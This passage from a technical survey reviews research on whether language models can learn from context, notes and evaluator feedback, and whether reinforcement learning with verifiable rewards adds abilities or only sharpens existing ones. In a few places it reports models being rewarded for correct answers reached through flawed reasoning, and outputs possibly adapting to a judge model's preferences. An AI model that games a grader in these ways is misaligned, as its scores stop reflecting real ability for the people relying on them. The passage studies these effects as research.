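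Min and colleagues (2022) gave the examples in a prompt random labels. Accuracy fell only slightly on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Random labels contain no information about the right rule, so the models must already have been able to do the task, and the examples mostly supplied the format, the possible answers and the kind of input. Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels instead, so that every positive review was labeled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. The largest models tended to follow the flipped labels, so they were taking the rule from the examples even when it contradicted their pretraining.

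Reversing a familiar task requires little learning, though, and there is no sharp line between locating a task and learning one. On the Bayesian account, a model that has trained on coins of every bias "locates" the 0.2 coin by estimating a number from the flips, which a statistician would call learning. The amount of information the model has to take from the prompt matters more for the ceiling argument. One bit is enough to choose between a task and its reverse, but learning several thousand words of an unknown language takes tens of thousands of bits, even at ten bits per word.

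*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "in-context learning", which means picking up a simple pattern from a few examples, and "context learning", which means acquiring new knowledge from a complex document and reasoning with it. Testing context learning requires material the model cannot have seen in training.

### Translating from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no presence on the web, but a linguist has written a grammar of about 500 pages. Researchers have tested whether a model can translate Kalamang with this book in its prompt.

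Early systems scored well at translating from English into Kalamang. The first had to work around a limited context window and scored 45.8, according to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025). The scores use chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the short strings of characters that a translation shares with a reference. Gemini 1.5 Pro could read the entire grammar at once and scored 59.1, better than the human it was compared with.

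Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubted that the model had learned any grammar. They also criticised the original test sets, which had only 50 short, easy sentences each, and the human baseline, because the person may have learned from the test examples during the test. They separated the book's example sentences and word pairs, which come with English translations, from its explanations of grammar, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores below aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they use chrF++, a variant that also accounts for word order.

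| Material in the prompt | Length (tokens) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples with word-by-word glosses, in a cleaner format | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

The translated examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of its benefit. The examples alone scored slightly higher than the whole book for translation into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers put the examples into a cleaner format. The explanations alone also raised the scores, but they may have helped mainly through the Kalamang words they mention, since scores across all the prompts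 closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt.

This is good evidence against the ceiling argument for facts. Kalamang vocabulary is largely arbitrary to an English speaker, so no short instruction could replace the examples. The gain depends on a large amount of information in the prompt, which counts against the argument even in the "few bits" sense of "latent". The same information was also useful when it went into the weights instead of the prompt. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the book's sentences, and it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, although it did worse into English (28.6).

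The evidence is much weaker for procedures, such as rules of grammar. Aycock and colleagues found no sign that the models could use the grammar explanations to translate. Grammatical information helped slightly with other tasks, such as telling a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words in the wrong order. There, the best prompt combined the examples with a list of the language's grammatical features and beat the examples alone by up to three percentage points. Stronger models may get more out of the explanations than Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2024.

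### CL-bench

CL-bench covers a wider range of procedures. Experts wrote 500 contexts, which include the laws of a fictional country, the manual of an invented product, a new programming language and sets of experimental data. Some of the material is invented, some alters real facts, and the rest comes from recent or obscure sources. The contexts come with 1,899 tasks, and the average input is about 10,400 tokens long. A context and its tasks took experts about 20 hours.

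A second model grades each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, with an average of 16.6 per task, and an answer counts as a solution only if it meets all of them. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the grader. It agreed with two other models in over 90% of cases, and human annotators who checked 100 of its gradings found it similarly accurate.

Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average when given the context, while the one model tested without it solved less than 1%. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher.

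The strict grading makes the scores look worse than the answers were. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 17 criteria of a typical task only about 24% of the time. Some failures also had little to do with new knowledge, such as the formatting errors in about 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers. But 55% of the failed answers ignored part of the context and 62% misapplied part of it (many had several faults). The models also did worse when they had to work out a rule from data than when the context stated it. They averaged roughly 11% on tasks involving experimental data, observations or simulations, about six points below the other categories.

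CL-bench therefore gives some support to both sides. Text raised the share of tasks solved from under 1% to 17%, and some of those tasks required models to carry out unfamiliar procedures. But the contexts also contained everything needed for the remaining 83%, so the models failed to use information they had. According to Dou and colleagues, the tasks provide new knowledge but rely on the model's own reasoning.

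Later work shows that better text can help the models solve some of the tasks they miss. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 11.1% of the tasks with the plain context and 16.5% when it also had notes on skills, written from the same context. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, solved slightly fewer without notes, at 15.8%. The notes put information from the context into a more usable form, so GPT-4.1's gain is better evidence of unused ability than of new knowledge.

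*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve methods for handling the context brought only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. The paper also traced thousands of specification items, the requirements an answer should meet, to their source. It found 95.5% of them in the task or the context and judged only 0.4% impossible to derive, so missing information can't explain most of the failures.

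More attempts don't seem to solve the problem either. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses messier material, such as everyday conversations and four months of bank statements. Scores were again near zero without the context. In a sample of 50 tasks, the share solved at least once rose with more attempts, but much more slowly after eight. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is learning from the context rather than too little exploration.

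### Notes that a system writes for itself

In these tests, people supplied the new material. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, let a model build up its own. The model answers a series of questions and keeps a memory M, a text that it revises as it goes:

answer_i = Gen(x_i, M_i)
M_(i+1) = Cur(M_i, x_i, answer_i)

Gen is the model answering question x_i with the memory in its prompt. Cur is the same model with different instructions, and it adds, corrects or deletes material in the memory. Cur isn't given the correct answers, so it has to judge whether a method worked without them. Another version also looks up the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them.

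The largest gain came on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with the memory and look-up. Early in the series it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved the program in its memory and used it on later puzzles. With the same instructions but an empty memory, it solved 19%.

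GPT-4o wrote the program, so its weights must have held the ability to do so. Once the memory had saved the program, the system no longer relied on GPT-4o choosing the right approach to each puzzle. A model with a one-in-ten chance of writing a working solver on any puzzle would need about ten puzzles to find one, and could then reuse it to solve all the rest. This is a very large gain in reliability, but it is consistent with the ceiling argument. However, the text layer also made up for a weakness in the model. Python did the arithmetic and the search, which GPT-4o did badly without code, so a harness can make up for a weak basic skill if the model knows how to use it.

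The instructions in Dynamic Cheatsheet also encourage models to write code, so its other gains may not come entirely from the memory. On a task of filling in the missing operators in equations, GPT-4o rose from 50% to 100%, but it reached 88% with an empty memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6.7% to 40.6% on five years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, but it scored 30.1% with an empty memory. On graduate-level science questions, the memory helped Claude (59.6% to 68.7%) but barely helped GPT-4o.

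A memory is useful only if later tasks resemble earlier ones and the system can tell what went wrong. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) studied agents that meet each task only once. Hu started from Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), in which a model keeps a playbook of lessons for an agent, and asked whether that model could itself improve with experience. Two variants gave the model its own lasting memory. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, neither variant reliably beat the corresponding version of ACE. In an experiment with a smaller model, the variant with memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse.

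The AppWorld result concerns this second layer of memory and is not evidence against playbooks in general. Hu notes that AppWorld suits the reuse of experience because its tasks are related and its interfaces recur. The playbook itself brought no consistent improvement on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark of tool use. Hu then examined 74 tasks that agents often failed and found problems with the benchmark in all of them. Only 35 also showed evidence of a fault in the agent. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, these figures don't represent the benchmark as a whole. Still, they show how a system can learn the wrong lesson by changing an agent's behavior after a failing score when the agent did nothing wrong.

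### Search with an outside evaluator

A system that revises its own text can gain new information only from outside. Let F be some fact about the world, θ the weights, φ₀ the starting text and φ_T the text after T rounds of revision. If the system uses nothing but its own outputs and random numbers, then

I(F; φ_T) ≤ I(F; θ, φ₀)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. However long such a closed loop runs, its text cannot reveal more about F than the weights and the starting text did together.

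A closed loop can still be useful, because the inequality ignores the computation that reasoning requires. A proof adds no information to its axioms, but a model that works one out may be able to answer a question it previously got wrong. A model may also be better at judging work than at producing it. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) tested this in *Feedback Descent*, using drawings written as code. (The first author is the Yoonho Lee who defends text optimization against the ceiling argument.) One model drew, GPT-5-mini compared the results and commented on them, and the first model revised its work. After five rounds, the drawings matched or beat those from a direct prompt that included the judge's criteria. But GPT-5-mini also judged these comparisons, so the drawings may partly have adapted to its preferences.

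An outside evaluator removes the limit set by the inequality, since each test of a candidate can bring in facts that the weights lack. Lee and colleagues show this with a search for drug-like molecules. The model writes a molecule as a string of characters, and a docking program estimates how strongly it would bind to a given protein. The score is

s = −Vina − 10 × (1 − QED)

where Vina is the docking estimate (lower means stronger binding) and QED measures how much the molecule resembles known drugs, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each test, the model receives the result together with chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds. It then proposes a new molecule based on the best one so far and all the feedback to date. Its weights never change.

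Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares two molecules. The first has a docking estimate of −6.8 and a QED of 0.824, so it scores about 5.0. The second has a stronger docking estimate, −7.1, but a QED of only 0.714, so it scores about 4.2. The scores alone don't show how to improve either molecule. The detailed feedback shows that the first lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps the second attach to the protein, so an obvious next step is to add one to the first.

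Over 1,000 steps, this method reached an average score of 9.91 across six proteins, compared with 8.90 for REINVENT, a reinforcement learning system built for designing molecules. For three of the proteins, the search beat the best of the 260,155 molecules in a reference database. The scores are estimates from docking programs, which are only a rough guide to how molecules actually bind, but they show that a frozen model can find candidates that score well above its own first attempts.

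Lee and colleagues also varied the feedback to see where the improvement came from:

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full feedback | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| No feedback (many independent attempts, best one kept) | 8.13 |
| Full feedback, but attached to the wrong molecules | 7.81 |

A better-or-worse verdict carries at most one bit, or at most 1,000 bits over the whole search, and verdicts were hardly more useful here than independent sampling. Most of the improvement came from the written feedback. Misplaced feedback was worse than none, so repeated revision alone doesn't explain the gain.

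AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over computer programs in a similar way. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the system uses the best versions in later prompts. Stanford AI Lab groups it with evolutionary methods, which keep a population of candidates instead of a single best one. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and Google DeepMind described this as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

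Such searches can reach results that plain sampling would practically never produce. Suppose an improvement takes ten separate edits, and the model has a one-in-twenty chance of proposing each one when it is needed. The chance of getting all ten in one attempt is 1 in 20¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If each correct edit raises the score on its own, the system can keep it and look for the next, which takes about 200 proposals in total. The weights are the same in both cases, but the evaluator adds information about which edits to keep. This works only if the score reflects partial progress.

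### What the model still has to contribute

Defenders of the ceiling argument can reply that the model must still propose and use each improvement. In the example above, an edit that the model never proposes cannot enter the text, however good the evaluator is. Results on the Game of 24 also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory as GPT-4o but kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its score rose only from 12% to 14%. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, often did no better with a memory than without one. Suzgun and colleagues explain that small models produce too few correct solutions to fill the memory with good advice, and also have trouble applying the advice. Giving them notes from a stronger model had mixed results.

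Models also differ in how much they learn from the same environment. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team let five models work on 134 tasks for 12 hours and fitted a curve to each model's average score:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the level at which the curve flattens, t_mid is the time the model takes to reach half of S_max, and β controls the curve's shape. The fitted maximum was 0.34 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.60 for GPT 5.5. GLM 5.1 had the highest, 0.63, but it would take 4.8 hours to reach half of that, so its maximum depends heavily on extrapolation beyond the 12 hours. If the curves are right, more hours of feedback would not bring DeepSeek V4 Pro to the level of GPT 5.5.

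The reply is sound, but it is much narrower than the original objection. A model that can read, edit text and write code can apply these skills to any number of facts and procedures that its weights don't contain. The weights still limit the skills themselves, but developers can try to raise that limit by training. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), for example, uses RLVR to teach a model to make better use of the language resources in its prompt when it translates a language it hasn't seen.

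## Does reinforcement learning only sharpen what the base model already does?

To raise the limit on a model's skills, training must do more than make existing successes more frequent. Critics doubt that RLVR does this, because it learns only from the model's own attempts.

### One round of RLVR

A round of training begins with a problem that has a known answer, such as a competition question with a numerical solution. The model writes a group of attempts, often eight or more. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, regardless of the reasoning. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

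If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. GRPO, a widely used version of the algorithm, uses a clip to limit how far these advantages move the model in one update. It stops pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved by more than a set fraction (say 20%) from its value when the model wrote the attempts. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

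A success has to occur before training can reinforce it. If the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 12,500 does, and the other groups have no effect on the weights. Training on easier problems may still raise or lower the success rate on this one, because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

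### Counting the problems a model solves at least once

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the sharpening objection with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so they made n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counted the c correct ones. The estimate for one problem is

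pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. With four attempts and one success, for example, three of the six possible pairs include the success, so pass@2 is 0.5. The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true chance of at least one success. Inserting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)² would give 0.44, and estimates of that kind are too low on average.

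Training can raise one measure and lower another. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems with probability 0.01, and after training solve one with probability 0.9 and never solve the other.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| pass@256 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The trained model is 45 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it has lost half its coverage. The base model overtakes it at 69 attempts per problem.

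### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, with versions of the same models that other groups had trained with RLVR. They used six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images. In those tests, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

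Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. In the main experiments, the sampling temperature was 0.6, which favours the more probable tokens, and a top-p setting of 0.95 cut off the least probable ones. Answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The largest k was usually 128, 256 or 1,024.

The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every benchmark. The base models typically caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook the trained models. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model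 had not solved.

Coverage also shrank as training went on. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. MATH-500 is a separate benchmark of 500 competition problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
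| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when coverage had hardly changed and was slightly higher on MATH-500. Some of the five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried also matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256. Later steps brought little improvement on new problems and reduced coverage more, so the narrowing may depend partly on when training stops.

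Changes to the training didn't remove the effect. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight raised coverage slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 a lot. Trained models also give less varied responses, so Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's. This recovered only part of the lost coverage.

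They then asked whether the trained model's reasoning was new to the base model. The perplexity of a response Y with T tokens, given a problem x, is

PPL(Y | x) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(y_t | x, earlier tokens) )

A response has low perplexity when the model predicts its tokens well. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues took 16 responses from each model and measured their perplexity under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to the lowest of the base model's own, so Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce this reasoning.

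The analysis covers only two problems, and it uses perplexity, which is an average over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The analysis is good evidence that the base model knew the general style of the reasoning, but it cannot show that the base model would have found the decisive step.

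Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much stronger model R1, and the distilled model scored clearly above the base model across the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that distillation adds new ways of reasoning. The difference makes sense because a teacher's solution shows every step, while RLVR's checker supplies at most one bit of information per attempt.

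### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had sound solutions for five of six problems (leaving out an unclear case), and the trained model for four of six. The base model was no more likely than the trained model to have solved these problems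 only by luck, though the AIME counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, using a stricter measure. Their CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning before it, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR training. A smaller model, derived from DeepSeek-R1, judged each solution several times.

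On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because its problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another competition set, where the base model soon found correct solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's many physics problems and free-form answers.

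They also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these come to about +1.0 and −0.43, so training favours sound reasoning even though the checker doesn't evaluate it. This result requires α to be larger than β and holds only on average, since a flawed attempt that reaches the right answer still gets a positive advantage. In the paper's own training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

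The main weakness of the stricter measure is the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and got similar results under strict and lenient voting rules. But a judge derived from a reasoning model may be biased toward solutions written in that model's style and mark a base model's terse but valid solution as incomplete. Programming is a cleaner test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross there too, so lucky guesses can explain some of the base models' advantage in mathematics but probably not the whole pattern.

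### Can RLVR reach answers the base model almost never gives?

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, approach the question through an idealised form of training. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability c. Among all the ways to raise the success rate to a chosen level, one changes the model's distribution over responses the least. It multiplies the weight of every correct response by the same factor e^β and then rescales, which gives a new success rate of

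c′ = e^β × c / (1 − c + e^β × c)

(Here β measures the strength of the training and is unrelated to Wen's β.) If c is one in 10,000 and the factor is 1,000, the new rate is about 9%. A very rare solution can therefore become common. But the correct responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another, and one with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

In this ideal case the success rate on each problem can only rise, so pass@k can't fall at any k. The losses in real models must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. Real training samples only a few attempts at each problem and uses one set of weights for all of them, so a change that helps with one problem can hurt another. Wu, Xuan and colleagues note that finding which part of a training recipe is responsible would require experiments that change one part at a time.

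To measure the losses, they compared the trained model's results with its starting model's question by question, using up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. If a model fails all 8,192 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about one in 2,700. In the table, "gained" questions are those that only the trained model solved, and "lost" questions are those that only its starting model solved.

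| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. A question that a model solves only once in several thousand attempts can move between columns by chance, which could easily explain a split of 16 to 23 but not ProRL's split of 48 to 175. Still, the losses are small compared with the number of questions that both models solved. The first four starting models had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

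A skill can look new when the models get few attempts but not when they get many. One test puzzle asks for a valid colouring of a graph with 20 points. ProRL-1.5B-v1, an earlier version of the model in the table, succeeded 88% of the time on its first attempt, and the starting model never did. With eight attempts, ProRL-1.5B-v1 reached 100% and the starting model 2%, but the starting model reached 41% with 1,024 attempts and 90% with 4,096. On a hard version of another graph-colouring task, ProRL scored 96% on the first attempt and the starting model 12%, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

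On other puzzles, the starting model did better than ProRL when both had many attempts. ProRL solved 84% of questions about family relationships with one attempt, compared with the starting model's 14%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved all of them and ProRL 88%. The answers are single words like "aunt", so lucky guesses may explain much of the starting model's score. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the programming tasks in LiveCodeBench. On one version of that benchmark, ProRL failed 21 questions that the starting model solved, and solved 10 that the starting model failed.

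Wu, Xuan and colleagues also measured how varied the models' final answers were. ProRL averaged 65.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 54.5% for the starting model. The entropy of its final answers, a measure of their spread, fell by about half, but its uncertainty about each next token rose slightly. ProRL could vary its wording more and still produce fewer different answers, so varied text is not a reliable sign that a model is exploring different solutions.

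Fine-tuning can preserve the same starting model's coverage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset of mathematics problems, once by fine-tuning on solutions and once with an RLVR method called DAPO. Fine-tuning kept or raised coverage on all six benchmarks. DAPO lowered it on four and raised it on the other two, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but behind with 256 (55.1% to 66.9%).

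### Training with random rewards or a single problem

If RLVR mainly strengthens existing behaviour, it might work with very little information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by replacing the correct rewards with uninformative or wrong ones. The first version of the paper gives these gains on MATH-500:

| What the training rewarded | Gain in points |
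|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics. The correct answer to a single problem contains at most ten bits if it is a whole number below 1,000, and checking thousands of attempts against it doesn't add any. The problem's text adds somewhat more, but far too little to teach a model mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from what was already in the weights. As discussed earlier, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 100 or fewer weights can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. This supports the same conclusion, because 100 weights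 of 16 bits each hold no more information than a prompt of about 100 tokens.

With random rewards, the positive and negative updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that such rewards can still improve a model because GRPO's clip upsets this balance. If the clip is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to rise above 1 to reach the upper limit, so the clip never stops an increase, but it does stop a decrease at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the clip can stop both increases and decreases. Random updates therefore tend to make the model's most probable choices even more probable. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of these choices was to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from the same rewards.

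Changing the prompt had nearly the same effect as this training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. Qwen's base models also do much worse with the official chat template, a standard wrapping for conversations, than without it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that much of this model's apparent gain from RLVR only brought it up to the level it had already reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers with official scores, argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat simple prompting, which requires no training.

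Wu, Zhang and colleagues also raise a more serious objection, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. The researchers suggest that random rewards led the model to recall memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism.

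To rule out memorization, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions that no training corpus could contain. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these, beyond what the researchers consider the base model's limit. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 results exaggerate what random rewards can do. Random rewards could still bring out real ability on other problems, since long arithmetic is a narrow skill and may have less to gain from a change of approach.

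*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account, partly because its own training data don't overlap with Qwen's, but that account is mainly about the test problems. Its more relevant evidence, as described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, is that random rewards produced gains in models outside the Qwen family and that, by its calculation, the clipping bias is too small to explain them. The review regards the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clip settings. It also reports that the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

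More recent experiments suggest that the prompts used in training matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards, using strings of random tokens in place of questions. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper's explanation is that the instruction still elicits mathematical behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthen. On this account, random rewards can help only if the starting model can already produce useful behaviour in response to the prompt.

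These findings make a higher score after RLVR weak evidence of a new ability, particularly for a Qwen model on an old benchmark. They don't show that correct rewards work the same way as random ones. Correct rewards did better than random ones even on the contaminated benchmark, and they were the only ones that worked on the clean one.

### One success in 256 attempts

Any model would eventually produce a correct solution by chance, so pass@k is evidence of ability only at a realistic k, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They consider 128 to 1,024 attempts realistic. Researchers can run that many, but few people would ask a chatbot the same question 1,024 times.

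Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one is right. A programmer with good unit tests can run 256 attempts and keep the one that passes. A user who wants to know whether a contract is valid has no such test, and would face 255 wrong opinions and one correct one. Taking the most common answer would not help if that answer is wrong. For this user, the base model in the two-problem example is not useful on either problem, while the trained model is useful on one.

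Current RLVR also leaves much of the base model's potential unused. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and after training with each one, the model's first-attempt score on the Omni-MATH test problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Lucky guesses inflate this gap, but if even half of it is real, better training could improve the model a great deal without adding new abilities.

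Making single steps reliable can also let a model complete longer tasks, as with the five-step problem in the first section. A pass@k test on the individual steps would show only sharpening, but the same test on the whole task could show the trained model solving a problem that the base model could never solve in practice.

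## When does reinforcement learning get past the base model?

Reinforcement learning gets past the base model if the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solves in a large number of attempts. This is difficult because RLVR learns by comparing successes with failures. If all the attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero, so RLVR learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond the base model.

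Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group contains something to learn from. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the group contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The share of useful groups is highest at p = 0.5, where it is over 99% for groups of eight. For very small p, it is roughly G × p. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1.2%, which means that more than nine in ten groups of eight on that problem will be wasted.

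Training on easier problems can raise the model's success rate on a harder one until some groups of attempts contain successes. Longer training and training on combined skills both rely on this. Other methods add information that a pass-or-fail reward lacks, such as a teacher's solution or a graded score.

### Longer training

ProRL (2025), a method from NVIDIA researchers, trains a model for much longer than usual on a broad mix of tasks. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's developers blame earlier negative results on training that stopped after a few hundred steps. Many RLVR methods penalise the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. ProRL periodically resets that copy, along with the optimizer, so that the model can keep changing. Its developers argue that the trained model solves some problems that its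 starting model cannot solve even with extensive sampling.

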